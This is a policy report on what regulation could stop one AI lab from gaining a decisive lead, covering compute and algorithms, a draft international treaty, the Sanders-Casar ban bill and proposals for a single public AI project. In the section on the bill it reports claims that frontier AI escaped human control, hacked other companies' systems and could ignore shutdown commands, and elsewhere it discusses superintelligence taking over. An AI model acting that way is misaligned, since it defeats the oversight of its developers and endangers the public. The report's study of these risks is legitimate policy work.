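# What regulation would be needed to stop one AI lab from gaining a decisive lead

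## What a decisive lead is and how a lab could get one

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are known as frontier labs. One long-standing worry is that one of them might gain a decisive lead, which is an advantage in AI large enough to let it dominate all rivals. No competitor or government could then catch up with it or resist it. Proposals for preventing this include a treaty against further advances, a single public project, a world authority over chips and research, rules that keep rivals level, and regulation of companies that go on competing.

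The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) called it a "decisive strategic advantage", the term most of the literature still uses. Bostrom meant technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The holder might use them to set up a "singleton", a single decision-making body above all others. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, would get to dictate the future. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the answer depends on the gap between the first project and the second, which depends mostly on how fast AI is advancing. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and a lead of a few months is larger when progress is faster.

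A lead of a fixed number of months becomes a larger lead in capability when AI progress speeds up. Suppose two labs are six months apart and AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month gap makes the leader 64 times as capable.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND modelling study, distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive one, which reinforces itself until nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance. The study models two economic blocs, but the distinction also applies to firms. Market share is a poor guide to whether a lab has a decisive lead. A company that sold its AI to everyone might hold nearly the whole market without dominating anyone because, as Grace points out, the copies would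 be working for much of society. A lab that kept its best model to itself could be far more dangerous, even if it sold nothing.

How large a lead must be to be decisive also depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may take much more than the power to destroy. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy without being able to rule it, because the enemy can retaliate. Any account of how AI could allow one side to dominate therefore has to explain how it would overcome retaliation. The usual answers, collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), are conjectures about technology that does not exist: cyberattacks that disable an opponent's weapons, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear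 deterrence, huge coordinated drone swarms, and automated factories to build all of it.

### Compute, algorithms and data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes three inputs to AI progress, which are compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the processing power developers use to train, test and run models. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into performance, and algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute. Data is the text, images and, increasingly, AI-generated material that models learn from.

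The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform in it, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). By early 2026 the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example that a million TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about six days, but real runs take longer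 because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

Growth in compute and improvements in methods multiply each other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six a year. Together that is a gain of ten to thirty times a year. A freeze on chips alone would not stop methods from improving, but it might slow them. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many of the measured efficiency gains may come from the growth of compute rather than from a stream of separate discoveries, since some methods help only at large scale.

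### Five routes

The most obvious way to get a decisive lead is to have far more compute than anyone else. Nobody was close to that at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's lab at 1 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. OpenAI therefore had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and the error bars for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily. A gap of that size becomes decisive only if the leader can use income from AI to buy chips that bring in more income, faster than rivals can invest. Sytsma's model includes this loop. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Three years of that would more than double Anthropic's spending relative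 to OpenAI's, which is a big change in the ranking but still far from domination.

A lab could also pull ahead with a method that nobody else has. A method that needs only a tenth of the compute for the same result is worth as much to the lab as ten times the chips, and it is much easier to hide than a data centre. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that even a published idea gives its originator an effective monopoly for a while, because copying takes time and effort. If the idea is secret, the monopoly should last longer. Secrets do leak, since researchers change employers, and rivals can imitate a released model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. But a lab can stop rivals from distilling its best system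 by keeping it in-house, where they can't question it.

Arguments about decisive leads rely most on the automation of AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe a sequence that begins when a lab has a model that can do most or all of its researchers' work. Human skill then stops limiting the pace of research. The lab can run many copies of the model at once to produce a better model, which does the research faster. This is called recursive self-improvement, and a very fast rise in capability driven by it is called an intelligence explosion. Rivals with weaker models improve more slowly, so the gap widens even if the leader does nothing to hinder them. A shortage of chips or energy might stop the process, although AI could perhaps loosen that limit by designing better chips. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has publicly established how far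 compute holds back frontier research. This route is awkward for regulators because it requires no product launch, and outsiders understand least about the systems that companies use only internally.

An actor could also seek a lead by taking another lab's work. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the capability without paying for the training. The thief only draws level with the victim, unless the thief has more chips to run the model on or can sabotage the original. A state has a simpler option, which is to take over the lab. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the research group Forethought on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do), considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can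 watch what it is doing and can seize it. That makes companies less of a worry, but a seizure would pass a decisive lead to the government rather than end it.

The last route is a covert project, an AI development effort hidden from the authorities that enforce an agreement. Bostrom thought that small projects designed for secrecy from the outset would be hard to trace, and they still would be, because some of the research needs little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s at their rated speed do that much computation in under a day, and OpenAI had more than 200,000 times as many at the end of 2025. Eight chips would not be enough to reach superintelligence, because testing ideas at full scale takes much more hardware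 and is easier to spot. But rules against AI development make this route more attractive, because even a slow covert project can gain a lead when everyone else has stopped.

### Six conditions for a sufficient regime

If rules block only four of these five routes, an ambitious lab or state will presumably take the fifth. Six conditions follow from the routes.

1. The regime covers every capable actor. Scher lists states with secret projects, established labs, and rogue academics or other small groups. A law that binds the companies of one country leaves out foreign labs and, usually, that country's own government.

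2. It covers every input. Scher argues that chip controls and research restrictions are both necessary and that neither is enough alone. The condition also takes in tangential research: work that nobody declares as frontier AI research but that would speed it up or weaken its regulation. Chip design is one example. Another is methods of training across distant sites, which would let a developer do without the large data centres that inspectors find easiest to see.

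3. It detects a breach before the lead is decisive. The task belongs to verification, the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Detection that would be prompt by the standards of arms control may be too slow here. In a short essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports simulations in which the follower tried to choke off the leader's progress once the income gap had reached fivefold. It averted the decisive outcome in over 90% of the cases that rested on accumulated chips and capital, and in only 12% of those that rested on an intelligence explosion.

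4. It can stop the breach. Knowing about a forbidden data centre is of little use if it stands on the territory of a nuclear power that declines to close it. A government can seize a company on its own soil. Against another government, Forethought's examples of leverage are threats of war and the withholding of components for making chips.

5. It lasts as the technology cheapens. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. Combine that with the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a doubling each year, and a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $2 million in five years. Strict rules would themselves slow both trends, so this is too pessimistic as a forecast for a regulated world. But a threshold fixed in FLOP or dollars will catch less each year unless someone keeps lowering it.

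6. Its own controller does not acquire the decisive lead. An authority that met the first five conditions would know where the chips were and what the researchers were doing, and would have the force to shut them down. It might hold the best models too. The better a regime does on the other five, the more harm it could do in the wrong hands, which makes this the condition most at odds with the rest.

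A regime is sufficient if it meets all six. This report applies that test to each of the five kinds of proposal. A regime could pass the test and still be a bad idea, because it restricts freedom too much or gives up too many of AI's benefits.

### If the advantage is large

People propose measures this strong for the case in which the first-mover advantage is very large, and there are serious reasons to doubt that it would be. In a guest note to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies normally spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might well overwhelm an opponent who has only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over one whose AI is slightly behind. On that view, a lab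 would need to gain a very large lead quickly, enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, which might be hard. Forethought takes the danger seriously but says it depends on how fast an intelligence explosion goes, how long it lasts and how far it can run inside one project without outside suppliers.

If leads in AI fade as they have in most industries, competition law and ordinary safety rules would be enough to keep any one lab from dominating the others, and creating an international body to inspect computer chips would be an overreaction. There is a case for stronger rules only if a lead of months could become permanent.

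## The case for banning further advances by treaty

If a lead of months could become permanent, the simplest way to stop any lab from having one is for nobody to build superintelligence. Under the other proposals, someone could build it and would then have to be kept in check. A ban that worked would avoid that problem for as long as it lasted.

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, explaining the reasons for each article and which older treaties it borrows from. They worry more about human extinction than about one developer gaining a decisive lead. They think developers do not know how to align a superintelligence,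 meaning to give it goals that people would endorse, and that a misaligned one would probably wipe out humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

The argument also applies for people who care only about who holds power. If a lab builds superintelligence and can control it, the lab may have a decisive lead, and Scher and colleagues estimate that one to ten people would then be in charge. If the lab can't control it, the AI has the lead instead. In both cases, rules about how the lab should behave afterwards work only to the extent that someone can enforce them against a superintelligence.

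Labs and countries are unlikely to stop on their own, since each can say that its rivals would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the ban has to bind everyone, and every party has to be able to check that the others have stopped.

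### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an Executive Council, which acts only when all its members agree. The council appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose specialists handle daily inspection and rule-setting, and each council member can veto that body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement would work without both countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

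The first article bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or letting anyone in their jurisdiction do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot safely test for this ability, so the draft requires parties to presume that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits on training is an attempt to build superintelligence.

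| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

In the monitored band, a developer must submit its code, training data and an estimate of the compute it will use. It may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, so the Chinese government could stop an American company from training a medium-sized model, and vice versa. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

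The hardware rules apply to any cluster of chips with more processing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find all such clusters and put them in declared sites open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so clusters below the threshold are too slow to be much use for a forbidden training run.

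Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. The technical body would normally approve chip sales within the coalition and refuse sales to outsiders. Even between members, sales of chip-making machines would need the council's consent, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. These controls would give countries a reason to join, since only members would be allowed to own large numbers of AI chips. Separate articles would restrict research that would make training cheaper, make chips better or allow training across scattered small sites.

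To catch violators, the draft relies heavily on national intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties must offer protection and asylum. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Penalties begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a party may sabotage the violator's project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. It must announce its target and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

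A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the other members may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence.

### Why the limit is below existing models

The ban would apply to training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the roughly 10^26 FLOP used in today's largest runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit, according to Scher and colleagues.

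The treaty's proponents would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting compute instead, because it is the best substitute that inspectors can measure. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, either. They chose a low limit because setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake, while setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful AI.

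The limit also has to account for improvements in training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today, and the hundredfold margin would be gone. A single discovery could remove much of that margin at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A compute limit without restrictions on research would therefore fail within a few years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some of the most important methods help only at large scale, the margin would last longer, because nobody would be training at that scale.

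Countries have agreed to limits below their existing stocks before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the Americans and Soviets to withdraw thousands of warheads. The AI limit differs in that it applies only to new training, so nobody would have to delete an existing model. This is partly because nobody could enforce a deletion, since developers have published the weights of many of these models and people everywhere have copies. The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to stop anyone from turning an old model into a much more capable one.

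### Would it be enough?

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. The draft focuses on training and lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. That assumption is especially fragile. If a model that can largely automate AI development already exists, they say, governments have to control what people run as well as what they train. That would be more invasive and might be impossible to verify.

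This assumption looks much weaker a year later. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, reports a November 2026 estimate by the non-profit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If METR is right, a lab could obey every limit on training and still use its existing models to develop better methods. That would break the treaty's research rules, but an inspector who sees chips running a permitted old model can't easily tell what the lab is using it for. A treaty that took effect now would probably need limits on how labs use their strongest existing models. The November 2025 draft covers chips, training methods and the tangential research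 that would undermine inspections, but it contains little on the use of existing models, so it no longer covers every input to AI progress.

The draft treaty's coverage of countries is broad. Much of it is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb, and Scher and colleagues accept that even one such failure with superintelligence would be too many. They expect a determined coalition of the United States and China either to bring the remaining countries in or to deny them the chips. The bigger gap is inside the coalition, where facilities that matter for national security may get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. No army would accept the treaty without a clause like that, but a government with a covert project would presumably put it in one of these facilities.

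Challenge inspections have a similar problem. They need the council's consent, and the council consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft has each country run its own verification effort and requires the technical body to pass on everything it learns. A government that vetoed an inspection would also look guilty. Still, for the two countries most able to cheat, verification ultimately depends on how well they can spy on each other.

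An open breach might leave other countries little time to respond. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. On-site inspectors would notice at once, but the treaty's dispute procedure gives the accused country five days just to explain itself. A run of 10^26 FLOP would only match today's largest models, and superintelligence presumably takes more computation, so other countries might have some months. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would extend the warning time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the use of existing AI.

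The coalition's ability to stop a violator depends on who the violator is. Sanctions and air strikes might work against a small country. The draft's examples are attacks on Iran and Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed could not be relied on to keep a promise not to retaliate. With nuclear powers, the draft relies instead on their fear of superintelligence. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to cheat, but one that thinks it could control a superintelligence might be tempted, because a covert project can gain a lead under a ban. The treaty is therefore more stable if leaders on both sides fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other's lead.

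The rules could adapt as technology gets cheaper. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately for 30 days. After that, both governments must agree to the change. This makes it hard to loosen the limits for a short-term advantage, but it also lets one government block a change that the inspectors think essential.

The draft does well at keeping the controller from gaining the decisive lead itself, which is the hardest condition for strong regimes to meet. The coalition would not build its own frontier models. Its technical body could test the models others train under the treaty, but governments would not get access to them without the owner's permission. Two governments would have great power over everyone else's AI, but neither would have superintelligence, and each could block the other.

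In its early years, however, the ban would tend to preserve whatever lead existed. Labs could keep the models they had on the day the treaty took effect, including those trained with 10^26 FLOP, and nobody else could train an equal. Scher and colleagues nonetheless list the loss of America's technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks. Preserving a lead matters little if the frontier labs are as close to each other as their stocks of chips suggest, but it matters a lot if one of them has a far better unreleased model.

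### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that the world would go without useful AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that a government could misuse the powers the treaty gives it over chips and researchers, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

The most common objection is that a ban would forgo the benefits of more capable AI. Responding to an American bill for a similar ban, ITIF (2026), a science and technology policy think tank in Washington, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical discoveries and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The draft treaty partly addresses this objection by letting people go on using existing models and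 encouraging AI research for particular purposes such as drug discovery, diagnosis and climate modelling. The world would still lose the extra benefit of more capable general models, and nobody knows how large that is. If general AI turned out to be the only quick way to cure some diseases, a long ban would lead to many deaths.

The ban may have to last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it that include a record, over years, of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They reject the idea that AI could make a short pause sufficient by doing the alignment research itself, because early human-level systems might be too weak to solve the problem or not trustworthy enough to be given it. They also doubt that the world could build defences as AI advances, because for some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons,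 attack may stay cheaper than defence.

Another possible condition for lifting the ban is a single AI project under global monitoring. A ban would give people more time to decide who should build superintelligence first.

### Proposals for a ban in national law

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, says the department would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as ignoring a command to shut down, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for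 up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The sponsors' case rests on recent incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also points out that all three had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuses them of racing ahead instead. The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story.

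The most important part of the bill for preventing a decisive lead is its list of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason, the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. It directly targets recursive self-improvement and applies even to models that a lab uses only internally. On this point the bill is stronger than the draft treaty, which tries to prevent such systems by limiting the compute that goes into them.

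The bill's wording is a problem, though, because it defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason complains that this bans systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both traits are on the bill's list. By their own account, then, the bill would outlaw models that frontier labs already have. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Some supporters may want to outlaw current models, but then they should defend the bill as a ban on current frontier AI, which is a much bigger step than a ban on superintelligence.

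Even the central definition is uncertain. The press release refers to systems that surpass human intelligence, while the summary includes those that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The difference could matter soon, because on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

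A numerical limit on training compute, such as 10^24 FLOP, avoids most disputes over wording, and Scher and colleagues point out that international agreements often use numerical caps for this reason. But a compute limit would forbid some harmless large models, and it would miss a dangerous small one if methods improved enough. A good law would probably need both a measurable limit on training and a narrower, better-defined ban on using AI to automate AI research.

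A national ban also binds only one country. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, favours an AI agency and is open to a pause that might last years, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). If the six-month estimate is about right, a Chinese lab would soon take the lead under an American ban. The sponsors answer that the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against development elsewhere, but that would not stop a foreign lab in the meantime. A treaty would still need something like this bill, because governments carry out treaties by passing domestic laws, as the United States did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

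Others are trying to get several countries to act at the same time. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot. He made the argument on the day the American bill came out. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the campaign for a ban in Britain and reports that ControlAI says it is working with legislators in several countries. Similar laws in many countries would make a treaty easier to agree, but without shared inspections, each government would have little assurance that the others were obeying.

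### How a ban could come about

Nobody involved claims that a treaty is close, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. Cappelletti writes that the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and that President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which some Republicans might support.

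Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that governments can take smaller steps in the meantime. They sketch a hypothetical sequence. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration on responsible AI development, promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, and starting to track chips. Later they would set up secure lines between senior officials, confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and give notice before large training runs. Then they would test methods of inspecting each other's chips and negotiate binding limits. The full treaty would take effect only after these steps.

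Arms control has usually proceeded in steps like these, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But the process is slow. The START treaty took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, while the claim that the AI treaty would be sufficient assumed that governments adopted it immediately. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets the hardware spread more widely, gives governments time to build secret data centres and makes it harder to monitor what people do with AI. If the talks took even three or four years, the limits in the 2025 draft would probably be too loose by the time anyone signed it.

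## The case for a single public project

People who doubt that governments will sign a ban, or that it would hold, may still not want a private company to build superintelligence. Their alternative is to let one public body build it and forbid everyone else to train frontier models. This would stop other labs from competing for a decisive lead, but the public body could still gain one, so the proposal depends on how well that body is controlled. The project could be national, run by the United States, or international, run by several countries.

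### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the national version in *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to matter militarily before it matters commercially. Elsewhere in the series, he compares the advantage it would give to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and killed 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

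Aschenbrenner sees superintelligence as a weapon and does not trust start-ups with it, because they cannot stop a determined state's spies from stealing the model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner also fears that the head of a lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government, whereas laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the government's power in check for centuries. And he expects competing labs to rush through an intelligence explosion, while a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run by a few months if its safety tests looked worrying.

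He does not insist on nationalisation. The labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected such a project by 2027 or 2028, and he mainly predicts that the government will step in, whether or not that is a good idea. His strongest argument for the project is about spies, because spying is already a problem. But this argument supports government protection for labs more than merging them, since a government could guard several.

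Congress received similar advice in November 2024, when the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It called for multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and national priority for the project's supplies. The recommendation includes no ban on training outside the programme. On its own, it would speed up the companies that won contracts without helping others keep up, which might produce a decisive lead rather than prevent one.

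Some people who favour public control are more worried about the owners of AI companies than about China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. An especially important difference for a monopoly is that no company was building atomic bombs in 1942, whereas the US government would now have to stop several rich companies from doing what they already do.

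The US government may have the legal power to ban training runs outside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could effectively impose the ban by taking control of the chips, without nationalising any companies. It is uncertain whether the act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

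Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case the government does. The most important ones set out how work could be stopped. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. At fixed points, such as before training a model or using it internally, the engineers would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. They could continue only with approval from a supermajority of a board of technical experts, which would have legal authority from Congress.

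Developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project would have to pause. A monopoly makes pausing easier because no careless domestic competitor can overtake the project in the meantime, though foreign competitors still can. The board can only restrain a president who accepts its decisions. The executive would probably control the data centres and their guards, so a president who ignored the board would have the most powerful AI in the world.

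### Why rivals might attack it

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that make a national project look necessary also make it self-defeating. The first assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. This requires a jump in military power that is sudden, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Without it, China would have no reason to race, so there would be no race for the United States to win.

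If losing the race would put either country at the other's mercy, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop the American project before it succeeded, since they could do nothing afterwards. A limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories might start a war, but a rational government could prefer that risk to permanent subjection.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack by China. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size needs data centres, power and supply chains that other countries can watch. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because China has more reason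 to attack if it can't keep up by stealing the research. Gathering everything at one secure site also makes an attack easier.

Aschenbrenner accepts that, at least at first, each side would have a tremendous incentive to strike the other's data centres. He proposes that the United States build a lead of perhaps two years and then, once it is clearly going to win, offer China a deal. China would accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. But the offer would come when China could see that it was going to lose and so had the strongest reason to attack, and China would have to trust a promise from a country that was about to become unstoppable.

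Even a project that escaped attack might go badly. The sudden jump in capability that makes superintelligence decisive would also leave engineers very little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as China. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive could stage a coup without help from the lab's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government project, which undermines his reliance on generals to refuse illegal orders.

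Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. They describe a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite unreliable inspections could be enough.

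The result depends heavily on how much a government values racing while the other side holds back. A government confident of controlling superintelligence might value that outcome at 12 points instead of 2, and racing would then be the better choice whatever the other side did. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. So *The Manhattan Trap* makes a good case that a national project is dangerous, but a weaker one that governments would choose restraint.

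### Intelsat for AGI

If a project controlled by one country frightens the others, sharing control between countries might make it safer. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a plan for this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a plain-English draft treaty. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

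Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the satellite network Intelsat began. In the early 1960s the US government wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which was planning a system that would mainly have served rich countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to own a network jointly. Members supplied capital and paid for the service, and received profits and technical information in return. A company set up by the US government managed the network and hired other companies to build it. By 1969 the network reached every continent.

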